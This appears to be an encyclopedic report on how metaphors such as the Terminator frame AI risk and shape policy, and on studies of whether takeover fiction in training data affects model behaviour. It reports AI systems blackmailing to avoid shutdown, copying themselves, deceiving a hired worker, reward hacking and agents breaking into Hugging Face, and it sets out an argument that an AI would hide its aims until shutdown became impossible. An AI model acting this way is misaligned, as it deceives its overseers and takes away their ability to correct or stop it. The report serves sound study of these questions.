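# Metaphors and framings of AI risk and their effects on priorities

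## What metaphors and framings do, and the harms they describe

Metaphors and framings of AI risk are the comparisons, stories and choices of emphasis through which people describe the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). People have compared AI systems to the Terminator, nuclear weapons, parrots, new drugs and consumer products. Scholars of communication and technology law study these descriptions because each tends to come with a view of who is to blame and what to do. People disagree about whether these descriptions change what the public expects or what governments and companies do.

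Here, a metaphor is a description of AI in terms of something else, including an analogy, that suggests how to judge AI and respond to it. Some writers separate metaphors from analogies, but *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, treats them together because people seem to process both in much the same way. Framing, a broader term, means presenting an issue so that some of its features, causes and remedies stand out over others. It doesn't require a comparison. For example, an editor can present a story about a chatbot as a story about jobs or about privacy.

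### How a comparison carries a verdict

The standard account of metaphor, from linguistics and philosophy, is Lakoff and Johnson's *Metaphors We Live By* (2003, first published in 1980), which argues that people think and act through metaphors as well as speak in them. English speakers treat an argument as a war when they talk of attacking positions, defending their own, and winning or losing. This highlights the contest and hides the cooperation, such as the time an opponent gives up to be understood. Metaphors also fit only partly. For example, people treat time as money they can spend, but they can't get an hour refunded.

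Their political example is President Jimmy Carter's response to the 1970s energy crisis, which he called "the moral equivalent of war". A war has an enemy, a threat to national security and a chain of command, and it calls for sacrifices. Listeners who accepted the word had accepted much of the case for sacrifice before anyone argued for it. Amory Lovins described the same problem as a choice between a "hard" path of fossil fuels and nuclear power and a "soft" path of sources such as sun and wind. His description located the danger in the hard path itself and could explain it without a foreign enemy.

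Entman (1993), in *Framing*, argues that a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgment and suggest a remedy. In the "cold war" frame that once dominated American foreign news, the problem was a foreign civil war, the cause was communist rebels, the judgment was that this was atheistic aggression, and the remedy was American support for the other side. What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes, because people rarely think of a missing cause or remedy themselves. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, since readers bring their own ideas, and this caution applies to everything below.

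In this report, salience means how highly people rank an issue among the problems they care about. (Entman uses the word more narrowly, for how noticeable or memorable a piece of information is.) A framing could change what people think about AI without changing its salience. For example, someone might come to see AI as very dangerous but still vote based on food prices.

### Maas's five stages

Maas argues that metaphors affect a technology at five stages, beginning with innovation. A comparison can attract engineers and investors to a line of work or deter them. Calling electric cars a "computer on wheels" may have helped to keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1. The opposite happened in the Soviet Union, where campaigners in the early 1950s denounced cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as bourgeois pseudoscience, and philosophers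 rejected the comparison between man and machine. Soviet scientists came to see computers as tools to think with, and their Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. By then the American defence research agency DARPA was several years into a $1 billion programme to build "machines that think".

The next stage is studying a technology's impacts, where the choice of terms affects which disciplines take up the work. For instance, the analogy between software code and legal text encouraged lawyers to examine what code means and does in society as well as how it works.

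Metaphors and framings can also affect the regulatory agenda, the list of problems that lawmakers take up at all. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines emphasized the injuries these weapons cause, which seems to have helped them. Vague labels can also help, because people who disagree about a lot can all support "ethical AI".

Once a problem is on the agenda, comparisons affect which remedies officials consider. In early debates on nanotechnology, people compared it to asbestos and genetically modified organisms. Officials who think of AI systems as products will look to product-safety law, which may miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a system.

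The last stage is legislation and court rulings. Judges often decide new cases by their similarity to old ones, so lawyers argue over which comparison fits. In copyright suits over image generators, the plaintiffs called the programs collage tools, while others compared them to an art inspector who measures pictures and keeps no copies.

Most of this evidence consists of cases that other scholars have put forward, and a case cannot show what would have happened under a different name. Engineers might have stayed with electric cars whatever anyone called them. A vivid name also does not guarantee that a campaign will succeed. By Maas's own account, the campaign against "killer robots" has been less effective than the campaigns against lasers and mines. The five stages are best read as stages at which a metaphor might have an effect.

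### An atlas of 55 analogies

Maas also collected 55 analogies for AI into what he calls an atlas and sorted them into five groups by the aspect of AI each one focuses on.

| Group | What the analogies describe | Examples | What they bring to policymakers' attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Black box; alien | Opacity and missing accountability; inhumanity and deception |
| Operation | How AI works | "Stochastic parrot", a mimic of language without understanding; evolutionary process | Bias and basic limits; unpredictable or perverse solutions |
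| Relation | How people stand towards AI | Tool; animal | Reliability and engineering; liability, and protection from abuse |
| Function | How people use AI | Strategic asset, like nuclear weapons; judge | Races between states; due process and bias |
| Impact | Side effects of AI | Societal pollutant; driver of existential risk | Unreliable information online; whether to pause development |

Metaphors for AI can contradict one another. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* contrasts "black box", which implies that nobody can understand how AI works, with "organism", which implies that scientists can study and explain it. "Black box" also draws attention away from the people who made choices about the system. Inie, Zukerman and Bender divide the subject differently, separating eight ways of talking about AI as if it were human, according to Making Science Public's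 *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025).

Some items in the atlas, such as "autonomous system" or "field of science", are hardly metaphors in the everyday sense. Maas includes them because plain definitions can steer people too. Maas cites a finding by Krafft and colleagues that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers tend to define it by its likeness to human performance. Krafft and colleagues suggest that the policymakers' habit may turn their attention towards future threats. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), many state committee reports in the United States relied on inconsistent metaphors instead of a settled definition.

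Maas doubts that there is a correct metaphor for AI. He recommends asking which features any comparison emphasizes, which it hides, what regulation would follow from it, and what one could have said instead.

### The harms behind the comparisons

A takeover story is a fictional or forecast narrative in which AI systems seize control from humans. The cause that worries researchers is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so a lasting takeover would be an existential catastrophe. Misalignment can also be far more modest, as when a system gives its supervisors a persuasive answer despite having the information to tell that the answer is wrong.

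In misuse, a person intends harm, such as a hacker who uses an AI system to attack a power station. Fallible automation, meaning systems that make errors but that people trust with important decisions or tasks, can cause harm without anyone intending it. For example, New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*. Such errors do more damage when people accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias.

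Harm can also come from the decisions that agencies, firms and lawmakers make about where to use automation, who checks it and who can appeal. Software that works as specified can still do harm if an agency uses it for the wrong purpose.

The phrase "immediate harms" groups harms by when they occur, so it includes harms with different causes among these. It covers harms that AI systems already cause, such as wrongful decisions, bias, fraud and misinformation. Fraud is a form of misuse, while a wrongful decision usually involves both a fallible system and an institution that relied on it.

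*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about very capable future systems, divides risks somewhat differently, by what drives them. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, in the sense that the system causes harm "knowingly", a word the paper defines broadly enough to include learned biases. Mistakes happen because the world is complicated. For example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs repair. Structural risks arise from the incentives and interactions of many parties, where changing a single person or system would not have prevented the harm. This category overlaps only partly with institutional choices, since a single manager can often prevent a harm by deciding differently.

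The paper then concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect testing and other ordinary safety engineering to deal with most of them. They also leave out structural risks because a developer can do little about them alone. This is reasonable given their threshold of harm to humanity as a whole, and they say that other risks matter too. But a wrong decision about one patient would never reach that threshold, and it is not obvious that a thousand such decisions would.

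Deployment means putting an AI system into real use, whether by the public, by customers or inside the company that made it. Pre-release testing means evaluating a system before any deployment.

### One cancelled treatment, three descriptions

Much can depend on how a harm is described, as an invented case shows. A hospital uses an AI system to manage appointments at its cancer clinic. One night the system wrongly marks a patient's chemotherapy as complete and cancels her remaining sessions. The next morning a nurse finds the cancellation in a list of two hundred changes and approves the whole list. The patient phones, reaches an automated line that repeats the error, and misses three weeks of treatment before a doctor notices.

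A reporter might call the system a rogue agent, where "agent" means an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Readers would then blame the machine for acting against everyone's wishes and worry about what it or similar systems might do next. They would hear little about the nurse or the telephone line. The remedies would be to shut the system down, monitor others like it more closely, fund alignment research and perhaps slow the development of more powerful systems.

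The patient's lawyer might call the system a defective product. Under this framing, the company that sold it is to blame, and the remedies are a repair or recall, compensation and stricter pre-release testing. The hospital becomes another customer that was sold a faulty product. Nobody has to ask whether software should have had the power to cancel chemotherapy at all, even if it worked well.

A patients' group might describe the case as a bad hospital decision. Managers let software cancel treatment without a doctor's approval, gave one nurse two hundred changes to check, and left the patient with no person to appeal to. The remedies are a doctor's signature on every cancellation, more staff, a way to appeal, and liability for the hospital. People who see the case this way can miss a fault in the software that will cause the same error in every other hospital that buys it.

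Which of the three fits best depends on the facts. If the developer had trained the system to free up appointments, and it had learned to cancel whatever it could, "misalignment" would be a fair description, although "rogue" would still hint at rebellion. If the system had misread a date, this would be a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense. If the hospital had switched off a check that the seller required, most of the blame would shift to the hospital. More than one of these could be true at once. An investigator would want to see the training records, the contract and the staff rota before choosing a term.

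*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of public texts and interviews with technology professionals, found that the need to assign responsibility is one reason people adopt a particular frame for AI. The question of responsibility became pressing in 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations' systems. In Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem*, a scholar of technology law objected that headlines about agents "going rogue" suggest the companies could have done little. The scholar argued that software with a goal and no stated limits will predictably try every option. But the word "rogue" does not by itself settle who is to blame. McCabe also used it in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, which reported growing calls to hold the companies legally responsible.

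Other people choose a comparison because it does assign blame. Harvard Magazine reports that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, liken AI systems to animals under medieval English law. They ask how dangerous a system is and whether anyone is responsible for it. A system that helps to rank emergency patients is a "pit bull", dangerous but owned, so the hospital or the manufacturer can be liable. The clinic's scheduling system would presumably be a "pit bull" too, though the hospital and the seller could still dispute which of them was liable.

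The wider debate on AI risk involves the same kind of disagreement. Critics of takeover stories think they mislead the public into watching for a malevolent machine instead of the people who build and use AI. Defenders think the warning is sound, however films have portrayed it. Another dispute is over the distraction hypothesis, which holds that attention to existential risk reduces attention to immediate harms, so that cases like the cancelled treatment go unaddressed. A third concerns iterative deployment, in which some developers release systems in steps and use what they learn from each release to make the next one safer. Whether that counts as testing may depend partly on whether one thinks of an AI system as software, which companies routinely patch after release, or as a drug, which they have to test before they sell it.

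## The view that takeover stories mislead the public

Critics of takeover stories object to the picture of AI danger that a century of plays and films has given people, in which a machine becomes conscious, turns on its makers and attacks. Not all of these critics deny that advanced AI could be dangerous. Some also suspect that the picture benefits AI companies, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful.

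### From *R.U.R.* to *Ex Machina*

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921. Čapek's robots are artificial workers who look like people. After a scientist at the factory makes some of them more human, they come to resent serving masters weaker than they are. They revolt and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has no body apart from the spaceship it runs. When two astronauts plan to disconnect it, HAL kills four of the five people aboard and tells the survivor that the mission is too important to let him jeopardize it. In *WarGames* (1983), the US military puts a computer in control of its nuclear missiles because some officers refused to launch them in a drill. A teenager breaks in by telephone and starts what he thinks is a war game. The computer,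 whose only goal is to win the game, tries to fire the real missiles until it works out that nobody can win.

The best-known takeover story comes from *The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel. Skynet, a military network, becomes self-aware, and when its operators try to shut it down, it starts a nuclear war to save itself. It later sends a killer robot in human form back through time. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines defeated humanity long ago and now draw energy from human bodies while keeping the humans' minds in a simulated world. Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina* (2014), wants to get out of the building where her maker keeps her. She wins the trust of a young programmer, escapes, and leaves him locked inside.

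The machines in takeover stories have motives that vary widely, and several bear people no particular ill will, but critics who attack "the takeover story" mostly mean *The Terminator*.

### What the stories leave out

In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in fields from computing to literature about what was wrong with popular stories about AI, for their paper *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). Among films, the interviewees named *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They thought popular stories portrayed AI as either a cure for everything or a menace, and blamed the media, science fiction writers and technology companies for this.

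Critics object to five features of the takeover story in particular: malice, consciousness, a humanlike body, a sudden awakening and a heroic rescue.

Stories that portray a machine as malicious hide the people who set its goals, which leaves the audience with only the machine to blame. One scientist whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed described HAL's killings as an ordinary software fault, because the system ranked the mission above the lives of the crew. Somebody must have specified that ranking, but several interviewees noticed that these films often don't show designers, programmers and operators.

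A focus on consciousness draws attention away from what a system can do and what it can access. Skynet becomes dangerous when it becomes self-aware, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that a machine without awareness is safe. But the scheduling system in the cancelled-treatment case didn't need to be conscious to cause harm, because it had permission to change appointments.

Giving AI a humanlike body makes it easier to film, but it also makes real AI harder for people to recognise. One interviewee pointed out that much of AI's useful work happens in factories, farms, supply chains and postal sorting, where storytellers and the public spend little time. Another expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator".

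The sudden awakening gives the danger a date, which in *Terminator 2* is 29 August at 2:14 in the morning. Real organisations hand work to software bit by bit, through contracts, updates and staff cuts, and there may never be a morning on which anyone notices that control has passed. The heroic rescue then suggests that a brave person can put things right at the end. It leaves out auditors, appeal panels and safety engineers, whose work is tedious to watch and never finishes. (*Ex Machina* and *R.U.R.* have no such rescue, so this complaint applies to only some of the stories.)

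The interviewees wanted other kinds of stories about AI, including what people hope for from it in daily life and who gets a say in it. One asked how different things might be if the first famous AI character had been WALL-E, the film robot that cleans up after humanity. Another, whose eyesight is too poor to drive, longs for self-driving cars, while their partner hates the idea.

Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews covered what experts believe about popular stories, not the stories themselves. They did not measure what the public believes either, so their conclusion that the stories mislead people is an informed opinion. Some of the interviewees' opinions are also out of date. One scientist dismissed the idea that AI could substitute for humans as "absolute nonsense", a claim that is hard to make so confidently in 2026. Almost all the interviewees thought superintelligence,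 meaning AI that far exceeds human intelligence, was more fiction than reality. Anyone who thinks that will naturally see stories about it as a distraction, so part of the critics' case depends on a forecast about the technology.

### Terminators at the Pentagon

American defence officials also use the films, as shown by examples Reynolds (2023) collected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", the problem of knowing what was in the mind of a machine that could kill. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made faster decisions, even bad ones. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, by contrast, told Congress that people had to believe military AI was "real and not just science fiction".

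*The Terminator* is about a weapon that its owners cannot control, but Work used it to raise the fear that the other side would have such weapons first. Reynolds worries that this kind of talk encourages an arms race. He also thinks it hides the less dramatic uses of AI in war, such as sorting surveillance data and helping to choose targets. Palantir, for example, said that its software was informing targeting decisions in Ukraine, and such software can affect who dies even when no robots are involved.

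The quotations show how senior officials explained their worries, but not that the Pentagon would have bought or built anything different without the films. Work may just have wanted an example that everyone would recognise. Reynolds's examples of neglected AI include large Pentagon programmes for processing military data, such as Project Maven. The department knew about those programmes, so if talking about films hid them from anyone, it hid them from the public.

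### Two films at Camp David

Two American presidents are said to have acted on AI or computer security after watching a film at Camp David, but the evidence is much better for one than for the other.

*‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) reconstructed the earlier case from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. *WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and Ronald Reagan saw it the next night. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about nuclear arms talks, Reagan described the plot in detail and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether someone could really break into the most sensitive military computers. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months of memos and studies followed, and ended with Reagan signing NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of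 government computers and communications.

New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy, but it relies on Kaplan's research and so adds no independent evidence. Kaplan also shows that concern about networked computers predated the film. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had described the risks in a 1967 paper, and a small group inside the government had worried about them for more than a decade. The directive's main author, Donald Latham, was a friend of Ware's and a former National Security Agency (NSA) analyst, and he knew that the agency was already hacking into Soviet and Chinese systems. The film seems to have prompted the president to ask a question that specialists could already answer. In Maas's terms, it affected the regulatory agenda.

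It had less effect on what happened next. The directive put the NSA in charge of securing computers across the country, including private ones. Congress objected to giving a spy agency that role and passed a law overriding the directive.

Reagan asked about the break-in and didn't come away worrying that a computer might start a war by itself, although the film's computer nearly does. In at least this case, a viewer took only the realistic part of a takeover story seriously.

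The story that a film influenced Joe Biden's AI policy is weaker. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI, and Fortune (2023) reported that *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI, had "helped inspire" it. In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, Drezner traced the claim to a few lines in a long Associated Press article. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with Biden, told the agency that if the president "hadn't already been concerned" about AI, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about".

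Reed's wording implies that Biden was already concerned. According to the same article, Biden's science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings, and his cabinet had discussed it at two others. Biden had also seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Drezner concludes that the film played a modest part at best, and that other outlets exaggerated it because it made a good headline.

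These cases are known because they make good anecdotes, and nobody has counted the films that presidents watched and then forgot. *WarGames* is fairly strong evidence that a film can bring a problem to a president's attention at a particular moment, but weak evidence of how often this happens. The *Mission: Impossible* story adds almost no further evidence.

### The argument in 2026

Critics of takeover stories now have to respond to reports of AI systems doing things that look like scenes from films. They usually answer that the reports leave out what the humans did.

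In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter compared two popular anecdotes with the records of the tests behind them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told audiences that GPT-4 could not solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots, so it hired a person through the site TaskRabbit and falsely told them it had poor eyesight. Gefter found that the testers had told the model to hire someone, and had given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card. They also steered it back when it lost track of the task. The other anecdote comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, who described a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. Its testers had ordered it to achieve its goal "at all cost", and had planted an email that explained how it could copy itself.

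Gefter concludes that today's systems don't want anything, and that companies have a commercial reason to let people think otherwise. Hinton told her that a sufficiently intelligent system that can set itself subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve whatever goal people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks this is a misunderstanding of intelligence. She points out that someone sent for a cup of coffee doesn't begin by gathering all the world's resources. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, believes a machine could care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, which would fall apart unless it kept maintaining itself.

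Their disagreement matters less than it seems to, because a machine can do damage without caring about anything. Mitchell told Gefter that a system with access to your bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it were only role-playing. On that view, the films could be right about what a machine might do even though they are wrong about what goes on inside it.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, also objects to the phrase "gone rogue", which he thinks makes software sound like a serial killer. According to Mitchell, whom he cites, OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet, and staff could have stopped the agents at any time had they been paying attention.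 But OpenAI's carelessness doesn't explain why the agents attacked another company once they had the chance. Geoff Brumfiel, a science editor at the American broadcaster NPR, observed that nobody had told them to.

Ball does not accuse people who warn of extinction of lying. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Ball accepts that he was truly worried. But he criticizes journalists for not pressing Coxon on how it would happen, or asking how Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, had arrived at a risk of more than 10% within ten years.

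Some of the coverage that month did use films instead of an explanation. Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) asked what the risk was and answered with *The Matrix*, *Terminator* and *War Games*, "take your pick". The three films show very different dangers, and in *War Games* the computer is only trying to win a game. The column then gave a better explanation, that companies are using AI systems they poorly understand to build more powerful ones. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *De ce se tem experții AI de dispariția omenirii* opened with Skynet's killer robots before it reached Coxon's warning.

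In NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, Brumfiel used a film more carefully. He compared the Hugging Face agents to Ava because the audience realises at the end of *Ex Machina* that it never knew what she was thinking. He added that he wasn't sure the world was heading for "The Terminator" just yet. These few items from a busy month cannot show what most coverage was like.

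### Stories as training data

Takeover stories might also do harm by influencing how AI systems behave. Companies first train a language model on a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, including film plots, novels and essays about AI turning on people. The model might learn from these that AI systems behave this way, and then do so itself, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

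In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down. Anthropic later said that the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). The company's researchers were more guarded. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat. Faced with an unfamiliar task, the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations from pretraining, most likely learned from science fiction. Consistent with this explanation, Claude behaved worse in one test when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

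Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about AI behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that admirable characters help, but weaker evidence that villains caused the problem, because nobody removed the stories about villains from the training data. Training instead on chats in which Claude advises people about ethical dilemmas, without any stories, reduced misbehaviour in such tests almost to zero.

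Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the cause more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four fairly small models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. Another got the same text with most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL, filtered out. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. All four then answered questions with two options, one of them misaligned, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own values.

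| Text about AI in training | Misaligned answers, topics covered by the added documents | Misaligned answers, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The bad documents had a small effect, which disappeared on questions they did not cover. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so neither 45% nor 51% suggests a strong tendency either way. The filter made more difference, but it removed sober discussion of AI along with the fiction, so the result cannot be attributed to takeover stories. After post-training, the model trained on the extra bad documents gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text. The good documents still helped after post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless,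 the model trained on them chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports an attempt to repeat this on a more capable model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. Researchers gave one copy 230,000 of the documents about good AI, another 230,000 of those about bad AI, and a third none, then trained all three to reason. On the same kind of two-option question, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than before. In more realistic chats and agent tasks the differences mostly vanished, and on one chat test the copy trained on documents about bad AI behaved better than the copy trained on documents about good AI. However, the documents about good AI did help on the blackmail test.

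A model can also pick up bad habits from stories that contain no AI. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser began slipping harmful suggestions into friendly answers after being insulted. The retrained model did the same in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Without those 100 stories in the training, the rate with rude users was below 1%. In other experiments, the model copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones, apparently because the helpful ones were more like the assistant it had already learned to be. If that holds for fiction in general, a polite helper like HAL may have a worse effect on models than the Terminator.

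Stories plausibly affect models, especially when developers train on a concentrated set of them, but there is little evidence that ordinary takeover fiction makes finished products more dangerous. The results also give writers little reason to stop writing it. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding examples of good AI behavior worked far better than removing text about AI, and many of those examples show an AI considering a harmful act before deciding against it.

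### Fiction as a warning

Vivid fiction can also prepare people for a real danger, including one that experts have failed to make anyone care about. The best example is *WarGames*. Its writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, doubted that a teenager could dial into a military computer, so they asked Ware at RAND. Ware, who had helped to design software for the real system, told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a connection open. He had given that warning in a 1967 paper, but it had never reached a president. Reynolds, despite his doubts about Terminators, also accepts that fictional scenarios can help military analysts to break out of fixed ways of thinking.

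Some defenders go further and argue that even the Terminator comparison is apt. But a film can be wrong about robots and still be useful if it gets people to ask how a system could fail and who could stop it. A critic can fairly answer that this worked for *WarGames* because its writers had checked the weak point with an engineer, and because Reagan put his question to General Vessey, who could find out the answer. Most people who see a film about AI have no such person to ask, and only experiments and surveys can settle whether they come away better informed or merely frightened.

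## The view that the takeover warning is sound

People who defend the takeover warning often dislike the films as much as its critics do. They argue from how companies build AI systems and, since July 2026, from what some of those systems did during tests.

### The argument in four steps

The argument starts from the claim that capable AI systems pursue goals. To pursue a goal in this sense, a system needs only to choose actions that bring about some result and try something else when one fails. A chess program pursues checkmate this way, although nobody thinks it wants anything. Companies build systems that do the same in longer and more varied work, because customers would rather hand over a whole job than one step of it.

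The second step is that training does not reliably determine a system's goals. Developers train a modern AI system by giving it tasks and scoring the results, not by writing a goal into it. Training strengthens whatever behavior led to high scores, including behavior nobody intended. In a well-known example included in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

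The third step is that keeping power and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal. A system working on a cure for a disease and one trading shares would both do worse if someone switched them off halfway, and better with more money, computers and access. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. Hinton's remark to Gefter about subgoals was a version of it. Mitchell's coffee example is a fair reply when the errand is easy, but it has less force when the goal is so hard that extra resources would always help.

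Finally, a system more capable than people could keep power against their wishes. Scientific American reported that Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, answered earlier warnings by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. Defenders reply that a system able to take over could also foresee this, and would behave well until switching it off had become impossible, or too expensive for a company that depended on it.

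The takeover argument doesn't require the machine to hate anyone or to be conscious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI takeover for two decades, told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018 that nobody serious on his side expected machines to turn spiteful on their own. "Everything here is supposed to be cause and effect," he said. The psychologist Steven Pinker has complained that stories of AI disaster project an "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. That is a good objection to some films, but the takeover argument assumes only that power is useful, whether or not a machine has an urge to dominate.

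Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, objects to the first step. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have written a book-length version of the argument, define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Chilson, quoted in This Is Common Sense, replies that this definition assumes the conclusion, because understanding the world and acting on it are different abilities. He is right about the definition, but the first step no longer depends on it, because companies now train text-predicting systems to carry out long tasks as agents.

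The conclusion needs all four steps, so small doubts about each can make it much less likely. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of a takeover at about 41%. Someone who gave each step 30% would put it below 1%. Extinction needs a further step, because a system that took control would not necessarily kill everyone. *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Michael Vermeer of RAND, who calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues studied three routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate. They could not rule extinction out, but they found that all three routes required human action and that anyone attempting them would face major obstacles.

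### What Skynet wanted

Most people who hold this view have tried to distance it from *The Terminator*. In March 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast that AI risk did not look much like the film, in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". In reply, skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the worry is like *The Terminator*. People may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. According to skluug, this possibility makes the story plausible enough to film and is also why researchers worry.

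As skluug pointed out, Skynet does not hate anyone. It "saw all people as a threat" and fought to save itself, much as HAL did. Both machines illustrate the third step of the argument. Piper's description better fits *The Matrix*, in which a program calls humanity a plague.

skluug concedes in the post that the time travel is silly and that the films make the war too even a fight, but argues that the real danger would be "worse than Terminator" because a much more intelligent opponent would leave people little chance. skluug suspects that people reject the comparison mainly to avoid sounding crazy. The post predicts that this will backfire, because a speaker who promises that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines wiping out humanity will confuse listeners.

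Several readers disagreed, and the author later conceded that the killer robots were the biggest weakness in the post's argument. Someone who hears "yes, like *The Terminator*" will probably picture a humanoid robot walking over skulls, and may conclude that the danger lies in robot bodies, when the researchers are worried about the intelligence that would direct them. The author also withdrew the claim that it was dishonest to reject the comparison, because whether one thing is "like" another is largely a matter of opinion.

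Given these concessions, the comparison applies to the machine's motive and little else. In *Terminator 2*, politicians fund Skynet, and the military then removes human decisions from strategic defence. The film therefore includes the kind of institutional choice that critics say takeover stories leave out, although few viewers probably remember this part of the plot.

Yudkowsky instead argues that fiction is evidence neither for nor against a forecast. In a 2007 essay he called the mistake of treating it as evidence "generalization from fictional evidence". A screenwriter invents the events of a film, so they cannot show what would happen in reality, and a forecast doesn't become less likely because a film resembles it. skluug comes close to this mistake by suggesting that people write about AI turning on humanity because it might really happen. People also write many stories about time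 travel, so the popularity of a subject in fiction doesn't show that it could happen.

### Big bang, low bar

People can think the four steps deserve attention without finding them likely. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the elastic seals in its booster rockets, had warned against launching in freezing weather. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

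Price proposes commercial aviation as a rough safety standard for a technology that might kill everyone. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or around one accident per 10 million flights. Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI, more than 10% within a decade, is about a million times higher. Even if that estimate is a thousand times too high, the risk would still be a thousand times Price's limit. Price admits the comparison is crude, and the aviation figure is a risk per flight, for which AI development has no obvious equivalent.

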